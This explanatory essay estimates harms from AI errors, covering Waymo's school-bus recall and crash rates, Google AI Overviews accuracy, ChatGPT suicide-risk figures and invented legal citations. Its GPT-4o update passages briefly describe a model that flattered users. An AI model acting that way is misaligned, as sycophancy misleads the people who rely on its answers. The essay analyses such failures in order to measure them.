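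accuracy with retrieval = 0.98 × r + (1 − r) × a × (1 − p)

| Model on medical questions | Accuracy alone | Answers overturned | Share of documents that must be current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, neutral instruction | 61% | 37% | 38% |
| Qwen, told to follow the document | 61% | 75% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 89% | 97% |

A fairly poor library helps a weak model, but a strong model gains only from an almost perfect one. Old policy pages may therefore do more harm after an airline upgrades its model.

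Putting a date on the document helped only a little. When Ahmed and colleagues also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 test cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 to 50. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points if the dates were accurate. The airline should therefore delete its old refund rule or mark it with an end date. But retrieval won't help much with a skill the model lacks, such as rearranging a complicated group booking.

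### Waymo's school-bus errors

It can be hard to tell whether a fix has worked, as it was for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too soon.

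The fault came from a software update that Waymo began releasing on August 20, 2025. The update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that makes them move if they are blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. With the new predictions, some cars wrongly classified themselves as blocking the bus.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of a vehicle driving around a stopped school bus on September 22, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on October 17, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo tested a correction, released it in stages to all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall on December 10. The filing doesn't say whether the correction involved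 retraining a model, but the steps were much the same as for retraining.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district disagreed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports five violations between Waymo's November 5 letter about the update and the district's November 20 reply. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists later violations, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, that a delayed update can't explain.

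At least one of these had a different cause, so correcting the original fault could not have prevented it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus on January 12. The car then sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

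Other violations may also have had separate causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by November 20. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

Testing the correction with real buses could reveal only frequent failures. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour session with two cars. If the cars had passed 200 trials without an error, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1.5%. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 45 violations.

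The district therefore asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo declined. Waymo has accepted a similar restriction elsewhere. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, it kept its cars out of conditions with a higher risk of flooded, high-speed roads while it worked on a permanent fix. Such restrictions reduce business somewhat, but they prevent errors immediately, even if nobody has found the cause.

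In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. At least 14 of the 24 violations Austin had recorded by mid-January happened before then, so NHTSA must also be counting later incidents or ones in other cities. These counts don't show whether the violation rate rose or fell, because they leave out how often the cars met a school bus. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This suggests that later changes worked better than the first one, although part of that period was the summer holiday.

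### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a maker changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For a model that needs frequent retraining, this could leave known errors in place for months. A law passed in December 2022 therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again.

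In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, explain how it will carry out and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The second of these covers most of the retraining procedure, including where new data come from, how the maker retrains the model, which results the model must achieve, and how the maker releases the update and informs users.

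Suppose a company sells software that finds an irregular heartbeat in recordings from one brand of monitor. Its plan might let the company retrain the model every year on new recordings, but release the new version only if it catches at least 95% of cases in a fixed test and does no worse than the old one for any age group. The company can't use the plan to make the software detect a different disease, because the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

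Setting the tests in advance prevents a maker from choosing favourable ones after seeing the results. It doesn't help with faults that nobody thought to test for, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the maker still has to watch how the device performs after each release.

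## From a small error rate to a large number of harms

An error does no harm if somebody corrects it in time, and many errors that nobody corrects do no harm either. The number of harms to expect from a system is the product of four factors:

expected harms = cases × error rate × chance that an error goes uncaught × chance that an uncaught error does harm

Suppose the airline's agent handles a million cases a month with the new model from the earlier example, which errs on 2.15% of them, or 21,500. The staff correct the errors in group rebookings, so about 77%, or 16,500, reach customers. If one in ten of those makes a customer lose money or miss a flight, the agent causes 1,650 harms a month.

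Each factor needs its own evidence. The airline can count cases from its logs and estimate the error rate from a marked sample, but neither source shows how often customers notice a mistake or what they do when they miss one. A wrong gate number, for example, is harmless to someone who reads the departure board. The uncertainties also multiply, so if each of the four factors could be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of up to 81.

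The factors must also describe the same cases. Suppose a wrong answer can do harm on only 1% of questions, and a system errs on 10% of those but on 1% of the rest. Its average error rate is 1.09%, and multiplying that by the 1% share of risky questions gives 109 dangerous errors per million questions. The true number is 1,000, because the system errs more often on the risky questions than its average suggests.

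The severity of harms has to be measured separately from their number. If 1,600 of the airline's harms cost $20 each and 50 cost $2,000 each, the 50 account for about three quarters of the total cost. A model that halved the number of small harms and doubled the number of large ones would cut the number of harms by 45% but raise their total cost by 64%.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google began placing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search results in 2024. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports a test that the Times commissioned from Oumi, an AI startup. Oumi ran two rounds of 4,326 Google searches, using questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, 85% of the overviews were correct. In February 2026, after an upgrade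 to Gemini 3, 91% were correct. The error rate fell by two fifths, from 15% to 9%.

But the answers became harder to check. The share of correct answers that the linked websites didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Combining the two results gives these figures:

| Per 100 overviews | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
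| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

The change may have affected how many errors readers catch. If every wrong answer lacked full support, a third of the unsupported answers were wrong with Gemini 2 but only 15% with Gemini 3, which would make lack of support a weaker warning of error. If the chance that readers miss an error had risen from 50% to 83%, they would have missed as many errors with Gemini 3 as with Gemini 2. Oumi didn't measure what readers caught, so we can't tell whether anything like this happened.

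Some errors are easy to catch. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the overview answered that there were no credible reports of his death. A headline about his death appeared just below. Another overview said the Bob Marley museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page without the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader who checked all three pages might still have believed the wrong date, though the mistake probably would not have harmed them.

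### How much the 9% can tell us

According to a blog post by Oumi, its software ran each search in a browser, captured the overview as an image, converted the image to text and collected the passages that the overview cited. Oumi then used GPT-5 to check whether the answer was correct, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

AI judges make mistakes too. Suppose GPT-5 rejected 3% of the correct answers and accepted 5% of the wrong ones. If e is the true error rate, the measured rate would be:

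0.95 × e + 0.03 × (1 − e)

A measured rate of 9% would then correspond to a true rate of about 6.5%. Oumi checked some of the judges' decisions by hand and adjusted its estimates for their mistakes. This correction is sensible, but the only sample size Oumi gives is 25 overviews, for the model that judged support. Even a judge that made no mistakes on 25 overviews could have a true error rate of about 11%, which is higher than the 9% error rate it would be measuring.

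The improvement between the two rounds is more certain than either score. If the judges made the same kinds of mistake both times, those mistakes would explain little of the difference. Chance would move each score by only about one percentage point if Oumi graded all 4,326 searches, but it may have graded fewer, because it analysed only overviews whose cited passages it could find.

The figures on support may understate how well the sources support the overviews. An overview counted as fully supported only if the cited passages backed every claim in it, including details beyond what was asked. Google's model may also have used uncited parts of the pages. Oumi acknowledges that it can't see what the model was given.

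Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Roughly 3% of the questions are probably faulty, which could explain up to a third of the 9% error rate. Oumi replied by pointing to SimpleQA Verified, Google's own fact-checked selection of about a quarter of the questions, where Google's models score within about three points of their SimpleQA result. But three points is also a third of the error rate, so the reply doesn't rule out that faulty questions explain that much of it.

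Google's point about real searches is more serious. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model failed during pre-screening, and it was meant for models without internet access. People who look up the weather or a shop's opening hours ask easier questions. If a tenth of overviews answered questions as hard as SimpleQA's, with a 9% error rate, and the rest had a 1% error rate, the overall rate would be 1.8%.

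The test could also miss errors, because Oumi checked only whether the overview answered the question correctly, not whether its additional facts were true. People also search for advice on health or money, where an answer can mislead without getting a date or name wrong. The 9% figure is probably too high for ordinary searches, but a trivia benchmark can't show by how much.

### Rebuilding the headline figure

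The New York Times article multiplied Oumi's 9% error rate by Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of those is 51 million. Sims rounds the error rate to 10% in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* and gets 57 million.

Both calculations assume that every search produces an overview. Oumi's test can't show how many do, because its software repeated a search several times if no overview appeared. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half of all searches produce one, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. Because this share is an assumption, the next table varies it. Its last column uses an invented error rate of 2% to allow for easier questions.

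| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers an hour at 9% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 11 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 5.7 million |
| 20% | 10 million | 2.3 million |
| 10% | 5.1 million | 1.1 million |

Even the lowest figure is more than a million wrong answers an hour, so the headline accurately describes the number as large. But the highest figure is about 45 times the lowest, and all of them are counts of wrong answers, not harms. The table would imply between 1 and 51 harms an hour if one wrong answer in a million did harm, and between about 110 and 5,100 if one in 10,000 did. Oumi's study has no evidence on what share of wrong answers do harm, and that share affects the result more than the difference between 85% and 91%.

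The Decoder adds that the study didn't compare overviews with ordinary search results. Websites contain mistakes too, and without overviews people would have read some of those instead. The harm that overviews cause is the harm from their errors minus the harm those other mistakes would have done, so for some kinds of question overviews could reduce harm.

### Growing use against a falling error rate

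If the error rate falls from 15% to 9% while use grows by two thirds, the number of errors stays the same. A 15% rate produces 15 errors in 100 searches, and a 9% rate produces about 15 in 167. In general, if the error rate falls by a fraction r, the number of errors stays the same when use grows by r/(1 − r).

| Fall in the error rate | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% (from 15% to 9%) | 67% |
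| 50% | 100% |
| 90% (one more nine) | 900% |

Growth of two thirds is quite possible for a popular service. ChatGPT went from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 800 million in October, a rise of at least 60% in six months. If the share of Google searches with an overview rose from 30% to 50%, the number of overviews would grow by two thirds even if the number of searches stayed the same.

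Users are better off in one respect even if the total number of errors stays the same. In the example, each answer is 40% less likely to be wrong, and the number of right answers rises from 85 to about 152. People who don't use the system benefit less. Someone whose opponent in court relies on a chatbot bears some of the harm from its errors, and the total matters more to that person than the rate.

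### OpenAI's figures on users at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies this share to more than 800 million weekly users and gets 1.2 million people. This is an estimate of how many people are at risk, not how many errors ChatGPT makes. If the share stays the same, each additional 100 million weekly users will add another 150,000 people.

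This figure estimates how many people an error could hurt badly, so in the harm calculation it belongs with the number of cases. It doesn't count errors, because these people may have received good answers or bad ones. A similar figure about a telephone helpline's callers wouldn't count the helpline's mistakes either.

The estimate is uncertain because such conversations are rare. OpenAI explains that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of users are at risk, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.08% + 0.07%, or 0.15%, of users. Of the 1.2 million people flagged, only about 640,000 would be at risk, and the detector would have missed another 160,000 who were.

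OpenAI also tested the model's answers on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated evaluation found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released in August 2025. The remaining 9% is a failure rate on difficult conversations, so multiplying it by 1.2 million to get 108,000 does not reliably estimate how many people at risk ChatGPT fails every week.

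That calculation doesn't work because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The test also scored conversations, while the 1.2 million figure is a number of people, who may each have several conversations a week. And an answer can fall short of OpenAI's guidelines without making anyone's situation worse. Clinicians who rated answers about mental health also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

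The relative improvement on the test may carry over to real conversations better than the failure rate itself. Failures on the test fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%, and OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory answers in real conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65%. If that is right, the number of people having such conversations would have to grow almost threefold to cancel the gain, so in this case errors probably fell faster than use grew. But OpenAI gives only the reduction, not the rate before or after it. If ChatGPT failed 0.1% of the 1.2 million people each week, that would be 1,200 people, while a rate of 1% would be 12,000.

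Severity matters most in deciding which error to fix first. The Australian Psychological Society's article mentions a family who allege that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A total that counted such a death and a wrong museum date as one harm each would be useless for that decision.

### Invented citations in court

Court decisions come closer to a count of actual harms. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

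The database roughly tripled in size in just over nine months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, around 90% of them written that year. By October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States, where 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

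An invented case has usually done some harm by the time a judge writes about it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the other side. The errors don't always change the result. Charlotin says some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

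The penalties show how much severity can vary. Vaquill found monetary amounts in 158 of the entries on US lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, although these amounts include legal fees as well as fines. Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. The database doesn't include the value of other losses, such as a client's weakened case.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models invent fewer legal cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations and a GPT-4o version from mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%.

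A brief contains many citations, so a small error rate per citation can leave a large share of briefs with at least one error. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, 13% of documents with 11 citations would contain at least one invented case at the GPT-4o rate, and 53% would at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make both shares lower. But newer models cite more cases per document, which means more errors even at the same rate. They also cite less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

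The rate may have fallen since then. Queen and Zou found in September 2026 that the best current models rarely invented citations. The court records can't confirm this yet, because a decision may come months after the filing, and the filer may have used an older model.

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, had expected better technology to end the problem of AI hallucinations. In February 2025 he knew of two or three cases in the UK. By October 2026 his list had 100 entries, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that it can't show which groups make errors most often.

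### What the court count misses

The harm calculation needs the errors that nobody caught, while the database lists errors that somebody did catch. What it counts is roughly this:

recorded decisions = filings that used AI × share with an invented citation × chance that someone notices × chance that a judge writes about it × chance that the decision is easy to find

A rise in any of these factors increases the count. Vaquill found 14 entries on US lawyers for 2024 and 207 for 2025, a fifteenfold increase. Even if every lawyer had switched from the best GPT-4o version to GPT-5.1, the error rate per citation would have risen only about fivefold. Much of the increase must therefore have come from other factors, such as wider use of AI, more citations per brief or more alert judges.

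The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that many invented citations go unnoticed, and that judges don't mention all the ones they notice. It adds that most US decisions come from state trial courts, which don't publish them where researchers can easily find them.

Counts from early June 2026 support the last point. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares Charlotin's figures with those of Lexis and Westlaw, two commercial databases that attach a warning to decisions discussing such citations.

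| US decisions | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The highest federal count is 12% above the lowest, but the highest state count is more than twice the lowest. Federal decisions are easier to collect, so the state figures are probably the least complete.

Lawyers on the other side don't always notice invented citations either. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which opposing counsel learned of them only after the court demanded an explanation. In another case, a court warned that undetected errors could lead to an outcome the law doesn't support. Such an outcome would be among the most serious harms, and it wouldn't appear in the database unless someone later found the mistake.

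We therefore can't estimate the total from the count without knowing what share of errors reach a published decision. If one in ten did, the 1,492 US decisions would imply about 15,000 filings with invented material, and if one in 100 did, about 149,000. The count also doesn't show how common the problem is among all filings. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases known at the time could be considered a tiny fraction of US litigation.

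Subtler errors hardly show up at all. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A judge can look up an invented case but may never learn that a brief left out an argument. If newer models invent fewer cases but still make these mistakes, the count of errors could fall while clients continue to lose cases they should have won.

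An audit can avoid some of these gaps by checking every document in a collection, including those that nobody complained about. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched large databases for each title and measured how many they couldn't find. Some references had always been impossible to match, for instance because of typing errors, so they counted only the increase since language models came into use. They estimated that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

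The audit also found that about 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal review, got past its moderators. It then tracked 2,241 papers with unmatched references that were posted on a similar site for biology and later published in journals. In those papers, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. If the same papers had gone through both stages, about two thirds of the invented references would have been published in journals. These figures don't measure how often readers relied on the invented references.

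Courts could audit a random sample of filings in the same way and compare the result with filings from before 2022. Software could do part of the work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It found 84% of the errors, but judging from its scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a person would still have to look up each citation it flagged.

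## Errors shared by many users, human checking and human error rates

Two systems can make the same number of errors on average and carry very different risks. Suppose a service handles a million cases a day with an error rate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent of each other, the service makes about 1,000 a day, and the number is within about 60 of that on 19 days out of 20. Suppose instead that all the errors come from one shared fault, which has a 0.1% chance of appearing on any day and spoils every case when it does. The service still averages 1,000 errors a day, but it makes none on most days and a million on a bad one.

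If staff can correct 1,500 errors a day, they can correct the independent errors, but on a bad day they would leave 998,500 uncorrected. The chance of at least one bad day in a year is about 31%, so a company could easily go a year without an error and conclude that its system is almost perfect.

A fault that affects many users is hard to overlook, and one correction can stop all the errors it causes. For example, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it.

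Most real systems fall between these extremes. If errors in any two cases have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors in n cases is:

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With a million cases and an error rate p of 0.1%, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 32 if ρ is zero, but about 1,000 if ρ is 0.001, which is as large as the average number of errors. A correlation far too small to notice in any pair of cases can therefore greatly increase the number of errors on a bad day.

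Shared faults also make tests less informative. Testing 30,000 cases without an error supports a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000 only if the cases fail independently. If the fault depends on the day and the tester runs all 30,000 trials on one day, they count as a single trial.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An airline could use another company's model to catch its agent's errors, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

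| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the researchers' figures imply that two models from different companies would agree about 74% of the time if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no published link between the two models.

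Agreement like this makes a second model less useful as a check. Suppose two models each err on 10% of four-option questions, and staff review every question on which they disagree. If the errors are independent and the wrong answers random, staff will see 97% of the first model's errors. But if the second model also misses half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, staff will see only 70%. AI judges have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

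Some answer keys are wrong, which weakens the evidence that better models agree more when they err. Suppose 3% of the questions have a wrong key, and every model gives the same true answer to them. Even if errors on the other questions were independent, two models that each err on 40% of those questions would appear to agree on 44% of the questions both were marked wrong on, and two that each err on 10% would appear to agree on 84%. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the more accurate models again had more similar errors. But they measured error as the distance from a human rating, so a mistaken rating would make both models look wrong in the same direction.

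Wrong answer keys probably don't explain all the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On those questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would produce, to 100%. If wrong keys were the only cause, the models would probably have agreed on nearly all of the 160. Some wrong options may also be plausible enough that people would choose them too, but neither study compared the models with people.

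Current models give similar answers even to open-ended prompts. In September 2026, Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays* reported that 27 of 44 models said "serendipity" at least once in four tries when asked to pick a word. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 94% of the time. Later releases in the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok families gave more typical answers than earlier ones, although the newest flagship models partly reversed this trend. Because these prompts have no right answer, the results show that models have similar habits but not that they share errors.

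### People whom every system fails

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the people who would repay a loan. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject one such applicant in 1,000. If they all use the same model, they reject the same 100 in 1,000, who then can't get a loan from any of them. Each lender's error rate and the total number of wrong rejections are the same in both cases.

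Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They tested whether it gets worse when decision-makers share parts of their systems, and found that it reliably does when they share training data. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for social groups, so an audit that compares average error rates between groups could miss much of it. Results were mixed for systems built on the same large general-purpose model, because much depended on how each developer had adapted it.

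Kim and colleagues simulated the problem with job applications. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same people.

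Some of this exclusion may be correct, however. Twenty firms that judged every applicant perfectly would also agree on the top quarter and reject everyone else. The simulation measures how closely the models agree, but counting the applicants they wrongly excluded would require knowing which ones were suitable.

A shared model may still be worth having if it is more accurate than the ones it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the usual view that a better algorithm improves the average decision in normal conditions but can lead to dramatically worse results after an unexpected shock. They argue that a shared algorithm carries risks even without a shock. However, Kim and colleagues cite work by Peng and Garg, who argue that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average. About as many people are hired in the end, and those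 who get several offers have more choice, but applicants whom every firm rejects benefit little.

### Checking a better system less

People may check a system less as it improves, which can cancel the improvement. The next table combines the error rates from the test of Google's AI Overviews with invented figures for checking.

| | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
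| Old system | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| New system, checked as before | 9% | 50% | 4.5% |
| New system, checked less | 9% | 10% | 8.1% |

In the last row, the new system makes 40% fewer errors, yet more errors get through. But once its error rate is below 7.5%, fewer errors get through than before, even if nobody checks anything.

Checking less can be a sensible choice for the user. Suppose a check costs $1 of an employee's time and catches 90% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the airline $20. Checking is worthwhile above an error rate of about 5.6%. If a new model lowers the rate from 6% to 4%, the airline should stop checking, and its cost per case falls from $1.12 to $0.80. But the share of cases with an uncaught error rises from 0.6% to 4%, so customers who bear some of the cost may be much worse off.

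Reviewers can also become less attentive without deciding to check less. An employee who reviews 50 cases a day sees seven or eight errors a day at an error rate of 15%, but only about one every 20 days at 0.1%. It is hard to keep looking carefully for something that almost never appears, and after a few weeks without finding an error, the employee can't easily tell whether there were none or they missed some.

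Drivers face this problem with partial automation, which controls the car but requires the driver to be ready to take over at any time. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that supervising such a system is monotonous, which can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. It doesn't address whether these problems get worse as the systems improve.

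Human checks often miss errors in other fields too. arXiv's moderators let through most of the invented references in submitted papers, but that doesn't show whether they would have caught a larger share if a worse model had produced them. To find out, researchers could give people the same task with models of different accuracy and compare the share of errors people catch. A human check can also introduce an error, as when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus didn't have its signals on.

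The airline could measure its own checking by adding known errors to the cases that staff review and counting how many they find.

### Waymo's crash rates and human drivers

An AI system's errors have to be compared with the errors that would have happened without it. The airline's agent makes 21,500 errors a month. If the staff it replaced made errors in 3% of the same million cases, the agent prevents 8,500 errors a month, but if they made errors in 1%, it adds 11,500.

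Driverless taxis are one of the few uses of AI for which this comparison exists. Waymo says its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The last two columns of the table follow from Waymo's rates and percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes at the human rate |
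|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% lower than the human rate, and its rate of serious crashes was 95% lower. The serious-crash figure is based on only three crashes, but even nine, roughly the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, would put the rate 85% below the human one.

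The human rates come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The US government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage don't include it.

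An independent study by IIHS researchers, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used a different method and also found a large difference. The researchers thought the main problem was that companies had to report even trivial contact, while people usually report only serious damage or injury. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

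Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers' 4.06. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes. The study is a preprint, and deciding which crashes people would have reported is partly a matter of judgment.

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps explain the low injury rate. Of the crashes with an empty car, 19% caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 45% of those with an occupied car. Empty cars do reduce injuries, but this reduction doesn't measure how well the cars drive.

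A crash rate also differs from an error rate, since a car can crash because of someone else's mistake. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Human drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars in 13 two-vehicle crashes, while Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle in two.

In the same study, Waymo's crash rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, but the number of crashes rose from 16 to 47 because the cars drove more than four times as far. Human drivers would have had about 160 crashes over the 2024 distance. Waymo's growth that year therefore prevented more than a hundred crashes if its trips replaced human driving, and added 31 if they didn't.

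Some robotaxi miles probably didn't replace human driving, because robotaxis drive empty between passengers and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. With an injury crash rate 82% lower, robotaxis would cause as many injury crashes as the human driving they replace if they drove about 5.6 miles for every mile replaced. If they replaced all human driving, overall travel would have to grow by more than 450% to cancel the benefit. Waymo puts the required growth at more than 80%, but this seems to confuse the fall in the crash rate with the growth that offsets it.

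### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough in these areas for a statistically significant result. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles they studied, so Waymo's record of none is only weak evidence that it has fewer fatal crashes than humans.

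Over 271 million miles, the same rate would give about six fatal crashes. Waymo's count is three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three of its crashes can have been fatal, provided that the police reports behind the count are complete. At least one crash was fatal. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes how, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

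If only one of the three was fatal, a driver with the human rate would have had about a 2% chance of doing this well. If all three were, the chance would be about 15%, which is too high to rule out luck. The human rate may also be too high for a fair comparison, since it includes driving on faster roads than Waymo mostly uses. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

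### Which human drivers to compare with

The average human driver is an easy standard in some respects. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works, because the human drivers include distracted people in old cars.

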